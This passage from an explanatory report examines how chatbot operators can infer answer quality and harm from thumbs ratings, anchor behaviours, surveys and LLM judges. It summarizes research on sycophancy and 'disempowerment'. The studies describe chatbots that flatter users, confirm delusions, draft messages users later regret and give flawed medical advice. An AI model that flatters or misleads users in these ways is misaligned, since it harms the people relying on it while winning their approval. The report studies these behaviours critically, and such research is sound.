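|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 4% | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 2% | 6% | 10 | 30 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 15% | 10 | 30 |

Mathematicians call this a one-parameter family of solutions, because choosing one number determines the others. If k is how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to leave a rating, then:

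share of good answers = k / (k + thumbs-down per thumbs-up)

There are three thumbs-down for each thumbs-up. With k = 1, the result is 1 / 4 = 25 percent, which is the raw average. It rises to 50 percent with k = 3 and 80 percent with k = 12.

A model's fit to the ratings can't show which value is right. In Morandi and Viswanathan's main test, a simpler model missed the true share by 26 points, yet the informed model predicted the ratings only slightly better, and that small advantage could be due to chance.

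Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can set the priors from their own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down by assuming that about half of the answers are good. With 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, this gives a k of 3. Putting that k back into the formula just returns the assumed 50 percent, and the same happens with any other counts. They say this isn't circular, because their priors are wide enough to allow for error. Wide priors do make the interval reflect the uncertainty better, but the operator still can't tell where in the interval the true value lies.

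An operator also cannot safely borrow k from another product. Morandi and Viswanathan expect thumbs-down to be more common than thumbs-up, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of thumbs ratings for Anthropic's chatbot Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. With one thumbs-down for every three thumbs-up, a k of 2.5 implies that 88 percent of answers were good. If k were 0.5, meaning satisfied users were twice as likely to leave a rating, the share would be 60 percent.

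### Narrowing the range with transcripts

An operator who doesn't want to guess k can calculate the lowest and highest possible share of good answers. In the example, 960 of the 1,000 users gave no rating. The share of good answers is 1 percent if all of them were dissatisfied and 97 percent if all of them were satisfied. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) starts from bounds like these and uses a language model's grades to narrow them.

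The operator has transcripts from silent users too, so an LLM judge can grade every conversation. Suppose the judge marks a problem as solved in 90 percent of conversations where the user gave a thumbs-up and in 20 percent of those where the user gave a thumbs-down. Among silent users, it marks 69 percent as solved. If s is the share of silent users who were satisfied:

0.9 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.69, so s = 0.7

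The judge can be wrong often, as long as its grades for equally satisfied users are unrelated to whether those users left a rating. With more than two levels of satisfaction, the grades may only narrow the range of possible answers instead of giving a single one.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,300 customer service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5, and language models simulating customers selected which ratings to reveal. The grades narrowed the average range by about 89 percent, from 2.05 points to 0.23. Judges that checked a specific fact, such as whether the problem was solved, worked better than judges that imitated a particular customer.

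The result is promising, but the simulated customers revealed about half of the ratings, far more than chatbot users do. The researchers also designed the process that hid the ratings, so the test can't show whether real customers satisfy the assumption.

The assumption that an LLM judge catches the same share of harmful answers whether or not users report them is doubtful. Users tend to report errors that are easy to notice, and the judge is likely to detect the same ones. Suppose 10 percent of unreported answers are harmful. The judge flags 80 percent of the harmful answers that users report, but only 40 percent of those they don't, along with 1 percent of harmless answers. It then flags 4.9 percent of the unreported answers. An operator who assumes that the judge catches 80 percent of harmful answers among the unreported ones too will conclude that about 5 percent are harmful, half of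 the true rate.

### Asking a random sample

The methods in both papers depend on how users who react differ from those who don't. ImplicitRM requires the probability that a satisfied user copies, and the thumbs model requires k. Operators can measure both by surveying randomly chosen users, whether or not they reacted.

Suppose the operator with 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down surveys 200 random users and all of them reply. If 160 say they were satisfied, the share of good answers by users' own judgment is about 80 percent, give or take 6 points. That matches the last row of the table, where k is 12. If the ratio falls to two thumbs-down per thumbs-up the next month and k has not changed, the share has risen to 12 / (12 + 2) = 86 percent. The operator should repeat the survey periodically, since a new button or a different group of users could change k.

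The same survey would help interpret copying. If users copy a type of answer 20 percent of the time and 40 percent of those surveyed say they liked it, half of the users who like it copy it. ImplicitRM could use that figure instead of estimating it from the copies.

Some people will ignore the survey, but it still leaves much less uncertainty than thumbs ratings alone. If 120 of the 200 users reply and 96 of them are satisfied, the share of satisfied users in the sample is between 48 percent, if everyone who didn't reply was dissatisfied, and 88 percent, if they were all satisfied. With thumbs ratings alone, the range was 1 to 97 percent.

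A short survey is likely to represent users better than a long one. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI chatbots, 81.4 percent of the people who finished used chatbots daily, compared with 28.7 percent of those who completed only part of it. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of the people who stopped early had rated it. Response rates can be much higher when users have agreed to give feedback. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 users agreed to do this after each completed analysis. They submitted 96 reports for 111 conversations, a rate that few operators of public chatbots could expect.

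Operators can also ask for a rating within the conversation, after a randomly chosen 1 percent of answers. This reaches people before they forget what they thought, and the low rate limits the annoyance. An open question can reveal more than a thumbs rating. Jin and colleagues paid 1,058 people to chat with AI models and write private notes on what they thought of the answers. One participant, an inexperienced traveler preparing for a conference abroad, found the chatbot's checklist generic, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown.

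A satisfaction survey would still miss the ibuprofen user, who would truthfully say she was satisfied. To estimate harm, the operator could instead have a pharmacist review a random sample of conversations. But if one answer in 1,000 leaves out a vital warning, a pharmacist who reads 500 random answers has about a 60 percent chance of finding no such answer.

The operator can improve the odds of finding harmful answers by sampling risky topics more heavily. For example, the pharmacist could read every answer about combining painkillers with blood-pressure tablets and a random one in 50 of the other answers about drugs. Each harmful answer in the second group would count 50 times. This is inverse propensity weighting again, but the operator chooses the probabilities instead of inferring them from user behavior.

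## Twitter's "See less often" button: deciding what behavior is evidence of

An operator can get a few reliable labels from a pharmacist's reviews and millions of ambiguous ones from user behavior. One compromise is to find a behavior whose meaning is fairly clear and use it to interpret the rest. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried this on Twitter (now X) in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They wanted to know whether people valued the posts that Twitter recommended in notifications. Value was a latent variable, meaning that it had to be inferred from what the logs recorded. The logs contained clicks, replies and retweets (reposts to one's own followers), but people also reply to posts that make them angry and click on posts just to find out what they are about.

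Twitter let people click "See less often" on a recommended post. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that anyone who clicked it did not value the post. This made the click an anchor variable, an observed behavior whose relation to the latent variable (here, whether the person valued the post) is assumed known.

### How an anchor gives meaning to other behavior

Suppose that 5 percent of people who don't value a post click "See less often", and that nobody who values it does. If 1,000 people reply to posts and 10 of them also click the button, those 10 are 5 percent of the repliers who didn't value the post, so 200 didn't value it and 800 did. We can therefore estimate, without surveying anyone, that a reply is 80 percent likely to come from someone who valued the post.

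The paper's main theorem generalizes this calculation. Take a group of people whose other behavior was the same. Let a₀ be the chance that someone in the group who did not value the post clicks the anchor, and a₁ the chance that someone who valued it does. These rates form a two-by-two matrix:

| | Did not value the post | Valued the post |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the anchor | a₀ | a₁ |
| Does not click it | 1 − a₀ | 1 − a₁ |

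Multiplying the matrix by the numbers of people who did not value and did value the post gives the numbers who clicked and did not click the anchor. The log contains only the second pair of numbers, so the operator has to run the multiplication backward. This is possible unless the matrix's determinant is zero:

determinant = a₀ × (1 − a₁) − a₁ × (1 − a₀) = a₀ − a₁

If C people out of N clicked the anchor, the number who did not value the post is (C − a₁N) / (a₀ − a₁). For the repliers, this is (10 − 0) / (0.05 − 0) = 200.

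The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- People who value a post click the anchor at a different rate from people who don't, whatever else they did. This keeps the determinant away from zero. It is the only assumption the theorem needs if the operator already knows both rates for every pattern of behavior.
- Clicking the anchor does not affect the other recorded behaviors. This is plausible for a button that people usually press last. The operator then needs the two rates only for the few behaviors that directly influence the anchor.
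- Once someone has clicked the anchor, the behavior that led up to the click reveals nothing more about value. This lets the operator calculate the two rates from cruder information.

Twitter did not know the rates, so Milli and colleagues needed that cruder information. They assumed that people valued half of all notifications, and none of a separate set that Twitter had sent at random. They then used reactions to the random notifications as evidence of how people behave when they don't value a post. Some people probably did welcome a random notification, and the researchers call this step a heuristic for getting a rough estimate.

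### What the Twitter data showed

The researchers fitted the model to three days of interactions with these notifications, covering millions of users. They also had to specify which behaviors influence which others. They first assumed that behaviors were related only through whether the user valued the post. The model then estimated a probability of −1.19 that someone who clicked on a notification valued the post, which is impossible. The table shows two later versions. Without any information about behavior, the researchers assumed the probability was 0.5.

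| Behavior | Probability of value, no link from opening a post to "See less often" | Probability of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Staying more than 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Retweeting | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Staying more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

In the middle column, a click on a notification lowers the estimated probability that the person valued the post. This is because people often opened a post before deciding that they wanted to see less of that kind, so clicks and the anchor tended to occur together. Once the model included this link between clicks and the anchor, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger than a click. Chatbot users also have to read an answer before they can object to it, so a model of their reports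 would need a similar link.

The full model could also weight the same behavior differently depending on context, which a simple list of weights can't do. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the person there (0.906), but not if they were already using the app (0.641).

The researchers did not report whether their measure increased clicks or time spent, because a measure designed to differ from engagement can't be judged by engagement. They turned instead to a handbook on educational and psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid:

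- The recorded behaviors cover enough of what "value" means.
- People act for the reasons the model assumes. People sometimes mark a post as a favorite to bookmark it or to end a conversation, for example, so a favorite would be a poor anchor.
- The results relate to one another as expected.
- The measure agrees with outside evidence, such as surveys.
- Using the measure has good consequences.

The study tested only the third, and its results are fairly weak support. The researchers added the link from opening a post to "See less often" after the earlier results looked wrong, so it is unsurprising that the revised model matched their expectations.

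The high score for replies may also be too high. If people who reply in anger would rather argue than click "See less often", the model will count many of them as having valued the post. A survey could check this. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a later audit of Twitter's engagement-based ranking, surveyed users and found that they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had selected.

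The anchor model's practical advantage is that nobody has to decide how many clicks a retweet is worth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that the ranking formula Twitter later published gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, and that platforms change such weights frequently. An anchor model can be refitted to new data when users' habits change, as long as the anchor still means the same thing.

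### When an anchor can identify harm

Milli and colleagues did not study harm, and the extension that follows is not theirs. But the algebra works for any hidden yes-or-no quantity. Let the anchor be a report that a response was harmful, and suppose that users report a share n of harmful responses, a share f of harmless ones and a share r of all responses. Then:

share of responses that are harmful = (r − f) / (n − f)

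The denominator is again the determinant, the difference between the report rates for harmful and harmless responses. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for errors in medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges, also on the condition that the denominator is not zero.

If users do not notice the harm, they report harmful responses exactly as often as harmless ones. The formula's denominator is then zero, and the report rate is the same whether 1 percent or 90 percent of responses are harmful. An operator can therefore infer the share of harmful responses from reports only if users report harmful and harmless responses at different rates and the operator knows both rates. The formula works even if users report harmful responses less often than harmless ones.

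A difference just above zero is not much better than none. In both columns below, 2 percent of 10,000 responses are harmful.

| | Users often notice harm | Users rarely notice harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that users report | 40% | 1.1% |
| Harmless responses that users report | 1% | 1% |
| Difference (the determinant) | 39 points | 0.1 points |
| Expected number of reports | 178 | 100 |
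| Effect of one extra report on the estimate | 0.03 points | 10 points |
| 95 percent margin of error from chance | ±0.7 points | ±195 points |
| Estimate if the operator thinks the rate for harmless responses is 0.9% | 2.3% | 51% |

In the second column, the margin of error is wider than the range from 0 to 100 percent. The operator would need about 860 million responses to match the precision of the first column. Even that many responses would not correct the error in the last row, where misjudging one rate by a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate from 2 percent to 51 percent.

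Studies of automatic graders have had the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check on AI agents that flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and notes that no reweighting of its output could recover the true defect rate.

Reports can mislead even when users often notice harm. In the first column, 98 of the 178 reports concern harmless responses, because harmless responses are so much more common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise found that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare. An operator who followed Twitter in treating every report as proof of harm would be wrong about more than half of them.

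The other two assumptions also seem less likely to hold for a chatbot. A user who types "that was dangerous advice" changes what the chatbot writes next, so the anchor affects later behavior. A report that follows a refusal is weaker evidence of harm than one that follows medical advice, so what led up to the report matters. A separate report button would help with the first problem, and separate estimates for refusals would help with the second.

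Expressed regret might be a better anchor than a report if the operator asks users a week later whether they regret following the answer. The ibuprofen user would have reported nothing on the day, but she might regret following the answer after she became ill and her doctor explained why. Regret fails as an anchor when the harm has not yet appeared, or when it falls on someone else, since a man who used a chatbot to track his former partner may not regret it.

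### Why the assumed overall rate matters more for harm

Milli and colleagues say that their assumption about how many notifications people value overall does not matter much, because it only rescales the results. In the full model, 34.8 percent of people who clicked and 6.8 percent of people who replied did not value the post. If they had assumed that people disliked a quarter of notifications instead of half, and changed nothing else, these figures would have halved to 17.4 and 3.4 percent. Replies would still be a better sign of value than clicks, and a ranking system only needs that order.

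An operator needs absolute numbers to know how common harm is. Suppose users report 0.5 percent of all responses and 1 percent of the responses they follow with a rephrased question. Suppose also that every report is correct, and that people who rephrase are no more likely than others to report a harmful response when they get one.

| Assumed share of all responses that are harmful | Implied share of harmful responses that users report | Estimated share harmful when the user rephrased |
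|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% |

In both rows, a response is twice as likely as average to be harmful if the user rephrased afterward. The operator could use this to decide which conversations to review first. But the operator put in the overall rate of harm, so estimating it would still take a random sample like the pharmacist's.

*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) proves something similar about the standing instructions people give AI agents. Whether an agent complied with an instruction gives no information about whether the instruction was worth having, no matter how many sessions are recorded. Records of harm can show whether an instruction ever does harm, but they determine how often only up to an unknown factor.

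### Why behavior cannot reveal preferences by itself

An anchor works because someone has decided in advance what it means. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some decision of this kind is unavoidable. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's preferences. The observer has to explain the behavior as the result of preferences and a way of acting on them, which may be more or less rational. For any set of preferences, some way of acting on them produces exactly the observed behavior.

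Suppose a man shows his business plan to a flattering chatbot every evening and ignores a more critical one. He may want praise and know where to get it, or he may want honest advice and be bad at choosing where to look. He may even want the opposite of everything he does and always act against his own preferences. More evenings of the same behavior would fit all three explanations equally well.

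Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that the man has no preferences and just acts as he does. Reversing both his preferences and his way of pursuing them gives an explanation about as simple as the original. They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to describe each human bias in detail.

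The result applies to anchors too. If a man clicks "See less often" on posts urging him to see a doctor, we can't tell from his behavior whether he would value those posts on reflection. Harm is sometimes easier to establish, because a blood test can show kidney damage whatever the patient prefers. But whether an evening of flattery left the man with the business plan worse off depends partly on what he wants.

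In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for users who misjudge how well their choices turn out. Suppose an option works 40 percent of the time, and a user mistakes a third of its failures for successes. The user will perceive success 60 percent of the time (0.4 + 0.6 / 3) and act exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does work 60 percent of the time, so no one can tell the two apart by watching their choices.

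An experiment can sometimes distinguish biased users from unbiased ones. If experimenters make the option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, but a user who discounts evidence against a firmly held belief keeps choosing it. The test does not work for every bias, and for a chatbot it would mean giving bad answers on purpose. That may be tolerable for film recommendations, but not for advice about medicines.

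### People who do more than they want to

People also act against their own wishes in predictable ways. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a person has a thoughtful self, whose preferences count as the real ones, and an impulsive self, who sometimes goes on to the next item without thinking. If the person wants n items on average and consumes m more on impulse, then:

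session length = n + m

benefit = n × (v − W) − m × W

Suppose v, the value of an item the person wants, is 2, and W, the value of spending the same time elsewhere, is 1. Someone who wants ten items and stops there gains 10. Someone who wants six and consumes four more on impulse gains 6 − 4 = 2. Both sessions last for ten items, so their length can't show which person is better off.

If a platform makes its content harder to put down without making it better, sessions get longer while the benefit shrinks. In the second case, the benefit reaches zero at six impulsive items. Beyond that point the thoughtful self stops visiting, so an operator would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. But Kleinberg and colleagues also find that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit if no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable.

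They also suggest ways for a platform to find out which situation it is in. It can ask people how long they want to stay and compare the answers with how long they actually stay. It can suggest a break and count how many people leave right away. It can check whether longer sessions come with fewer visitors. The companion chatbots described earlier would probably do badly on the first test, since many people kept writing after saying they wanted to go.

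### How far modest assumptions can go

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair", because a few assumptions about people might be enough to infer the rest from data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives a small example. In one kind of reward model, comparisons between responses can't determine both how good a response is and how much opinions of it vary, since scaling both up together leaves the predictions unchanged. Adding labels for whether a response passes each of two fixed thresholds determines both.

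*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate usefulness from impulse by when people come back. It assumes that useful and impulsive sessions both make another visit more likely, but that the effect of impulse fades faster. Suppose a session of celebrity gossip adds 0.8 visits per day at first and loses half its effect every day, while a useful session adds 0.2 and loses half its effect every week. On the first day, the gossip looks four times as good. A week later, it adds only about 0.006 visits per day, while the useful session still adds 0.1.

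Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects. In simulations, recommending content by its estimated usefulness served users much better than maximizing engagement. They did not test the method on real users.

An operator can test part of their assumption by checking whether visits follow a fast and a slow pattern, and by surveying people to see whether the sessions with lasting effects are the ones they found useful. Timing alone can't show that the slow effect reflects usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model, so someone who returned to a companion chatbot for months out of dependence would appear to find it very useful.

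## Harmful conversations that users rate well

Comparing harm with approval requires data on both for the same conversations, and most of the datasets described so far contain only approval. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, comes closer to having both. The researchers used language models to find conversations that put users at risk of one kind of harm, then examined how users had rated them.

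### What the study counted

The study calls the harm disempowerment, which occurs when people come to believe false things, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's unfounded belief that colleagues are spying on her (reality distortion), call her partner toxic (value judgment distortion), or write a breakup message that she sends unchanged (action distortion).

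A response can have this potential without being harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a tired user who has skipped lunch and has a report due asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. Both sample answers say to eat and then go back to the report. The paper classes the first as disempowering because it gives orders, though few people would call it harmful. It classes the second as acceptable because that answer adds that the user knows the situation best.

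The researchers sampled about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as requests to debug code. It also removed requests for harmful help, so the study leaves out users who thank a chatbot for complying with a dangerous request. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,233 conversations from "none" to "severe". In a post about the study, Anthropic distinguishes someone who asks whether to send a message now from someone who hands over every decision.

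Severe reality distortion potential, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common and varied by topic, appearing in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software.

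To check the grades, one person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same grade 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. That agreement is decent, but it is weak evidence that a rate as low as 0.076 percent, or roughly 1,140 conversations, is accurate. If Opus wrongly graded even one in 200 of the filtered conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up nearly half of the 1,140. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out, even though the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. In a separate test, the first filter removed about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which would make the true rate higher. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

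### How users rated these conversations

The researchers examined 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8 percent were positive. The researchers compared this average with the ratings of conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and of those where the transcript suggested that distortion had happened.

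| Kind of distortion | Ratings when it was a risk | Ratings when it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

Ratings therefore fell once harm had occurred if the harm was an action or value judgment the user came to regret, but not if it was a false belief.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. The instructions for grading reality distortion treat a user's continued questioning of the chatbot as a sign of little or no distortion, so a user who argued about the spying colleagues and then clicked thumbs-down would probably not have been in the high-risk group. The definitions also partly explain the low ratings for actions, because the researchers counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret, resentment or something similar.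 They usually counted a false belief only if the user stated it with conviction, for instance by thanking the chatbot for opening their eyes, and people who say that are likely to click thumbs-up.

Timing could also explain some of the difference. Between 73 and 76 percent of ratings were positive in the last three months of 2024, compared with 81 to 84 percent from June to October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common, especially after May 2025. Regardless of content, a conversation from those later months had about an 83 percent chance of a thumbs-up, 3 points above the average for the whole period. The researchers found the same pattern within every topic, but that doesn't rule out an effect of time.

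The ratings have other limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, which may run to more than a hundred exchanges, so a user may have liked a recipe at the end rather than flattery in the middle. Users also choose whether to rate. They didn't see an alternative answer either, so the user who liked hearing that her colleagues were spying on her might have liked a gentle correction just as much.

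The study establishes that some people adopt false beliefs during a conversation and rate it highly. An operator who looked for harm only in conversations rated thumbs-down would miss these cases. We can't infer from the study how people usually rate a conversation that misleads them.

The researchers also looked for a sign of approval in what people chose to talk about. Mental health made up a larger share of rated conversations in months when more of the rated conversations had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. For software, the correlation was −0.92. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because each comes from about 14 months of data and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated. The researchers point out that the same pattern could arise even if users disliked disempowerment in every topic, as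 long as they disliked it less in some topics than in others.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favor disempowering answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 conversations meant to elicit such answers, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and the reward model, which was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, chose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as the responses overall. It had apparently not learned either to strongly prefer disempowering answers or to avoid them.

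### Regret, and beliefs that last

The transcripts help explain why ratings fell for actions but not for beliefs. To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model summarize groups of similar conversations instead of reading the transcripts themselves. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once, and some said the message had not sounded like them. In another group of about 50, people had adopted conspiracy theories and similar beliefs. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held the belief.

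The sender of a message learns quickly that something went wrong if the recipient is hurt or stops answering. A person who believes in a conspiracy has no comparable test, because they can decide that a friend who objects is part of it. In most of the conversations with reality distortion potential, the user asked for confirmation and then built on it, and the claims grew more elaborate.

Users may also rate a response before they regret acting on it. Someone who asks for a breakup message on Monday evening may click thumbs-up when the draft appears, send it, and regret it on Tuesday. The researchers could detect regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and expressed it. They found evidence of distorted actions in 0.018 percent of the December conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent, and they consider these figures lower bounds. They found no distorted value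 judgments in that sample.

Users who come back are unlikely to be typical. Some people in the study reported to the chatbot after every step and asked what to do next, so they had many chances to mention regret, while others took the draft and never returned. This could partly explain why signs of actual harm were more common among people who were emotionally attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. They may have suffered more harm, but they may also have told the chatbot more about their lives.

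Asking people a few days later whether they would send the message again would catch more of this regret, but a similar question would not work for the user who thinks her colleagues are spying on her, because she would say the chatbot had been right.

### Experiments that offer an alternative

Experiments can provide a comparison that ratings of old conversations lack, because researchers decide which versions of a model people see. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of people seeking personal advice. In the fifth, 500 people described a problem and briefly discussed it with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their views. Participants did not know which was which.

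When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent of people chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third or so expected if they had no preference. Those who chose the agreeable version were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but not significantly more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. An operator who saw only the choices might conclude that people found the agreeable version's advice better.

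The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 sessions with one version of the chatbot, discussing a personal topic in each, while a control group used no chatbot. The researchers picked topics in which users were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreeing with them could do harm. After each session, people who used the agreeable version rated the conversation as more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to follow the advice than people who used either of the other versions.

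They were also less satisfied with their real-world interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version. They spent as much time with others as before, but they felt the chatbot understood them nearly as well as their friends and family did. A company with only the session ratings would have seen an improvement, because the fall in satisfaction appeared in separate weekly questions about life outside the chat.

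This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that people approve of conversations that harm them, but the harm is small and somewhat uncertain. The researchers planned social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and it records how people felt rather than whether their friendships suffered. They found no detectable effect on intellectual humility. In an additional study of 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked with a neutral one.

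In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people rated an accurate chatbot lower than more agreeable ones. Satisfaction with the accurate version averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. People did not rate the most flattering version significantly differently from the one without instructions, although the flattering version was far less accurate under pressure.

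There are two reasons to be cautious about these ratings. People gave them after discussing policies such as a four-day workweek, where they may have had few chances to notice a factual error. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone along with its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone. Users of the accurate version became less confident in their opinions in 13.9 percent of discussions, compared with 3.6 percent for the version without instructions. This may have helped or harmed them, depending on whether they had good reason to be confident.

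### Can readers recognize wrong medical advice?

Experts can judge answers to medical questions independently of what readers think. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no".

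One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor on HealthTap said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. To someone without medical training, that answer could easily sound more careful than the doctor's.

In the main experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written them. They imagined that they were the patient.

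| Answer | Readers who considered it valid | Trust, out of 5 | Willingness to follow it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers rejected 13 percent of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5 percent of the high-accuracy ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But they accepted most of the low-accuracy answers, and the differences in willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance.

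The paper's title overstates its evidence. An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes", so answers in that group were not necessarily wrong, let alone dangerous. The physicians also knew that a computer had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers below doctors' answers, but six who did not know it found no significant difference. Some of the answers that readers supposedly trusted too much may therefore have been acceptable.

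GPT-3 is also an old model, and current models make fewer medical errors. That should reduce harm, but readers may still not recognize the errors that remain, especially omissions such as the missing kidney warning in the ibuprofen answer.

### People who notice the flattery

Some users recognize sycophancy and object to it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. One person running a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others reworded a question to see whether the answer changed, or compared ChatGPT's praise with another chatbot's reaction.

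After noticing ChatGPT's sycophancy, some users wrote custom instructions telling it to challenge them. About 8 percent of the discussion concerned instructions of this kind. Other users learned to skip the compliments, switched to a competitor, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

The researchers estimated that 9.5 percent of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10 percent expressed positive ones. Several people appreciated the validation during a mental health crisis or after abuse, and a few credited it with saving their lives. If these people are right, agreeable answers may help some people and harm others.

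These percentages don't measure how many users notice sycophancy. The researchers searched for posts with 73 keywords related to it, so they mostly found people who had something to say about it. They also estimated the percentages by counting emotional words, which can misclassify sarcasm or a complaint about something else. Still, the study is good evidence that some users notice.

Much of what these people did would be hard to interpret in a log. The founder who tested ChatGPT with bad ideas sent the same messages as a founder who believed in them. Someone who asks a question twice from opposite sides appears to be rephrasing. Some anxious users also repeated themselves. According to *Who's in Charge?*, they kept asking whether they would be all right, even though Claude's answer stayed the same. Their repetition was a sign of a problem that a better answer might not solve.

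Standing instructions such as "tell me when I'm wrong" are more informative because they are a fairly clear complaint about earlier answers. An operator could count how often they appear after a new version is released. But people write them only after noticing the problem. One Reddit user worked on a project with ChatGPT's encouragement, then gave the project up after concluding that the encouragement was empty. Until then, the user's behavior would have looked like that of a satisfied user.

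### When harm is rare

Even a signal that responds to harm will mostly produce false alarms if harm is rare. Take severe reality distortion potential as a stand-in for harm and imagine a signal that fires in half of the affected conversations and in 5 percent of all others. In a million conversations:

| | Harmful | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |
| Signal fires | 380 | 49,962 | 50,342 |

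Of the 50,342 conversations that the signal flags, 380 (about 0.75 percent) are harmful and the rest are false alarms.

Making the signal more sensitive would not help much. If it flagged every harmful conversation and still flagged 5 percent of the others, only about 1.5 percent of the flagged conversations would be harmful. If it flagged half of the harmful conversations, it could flag only 0.038 percent of the others for half of the flagged conversations to be harmful.

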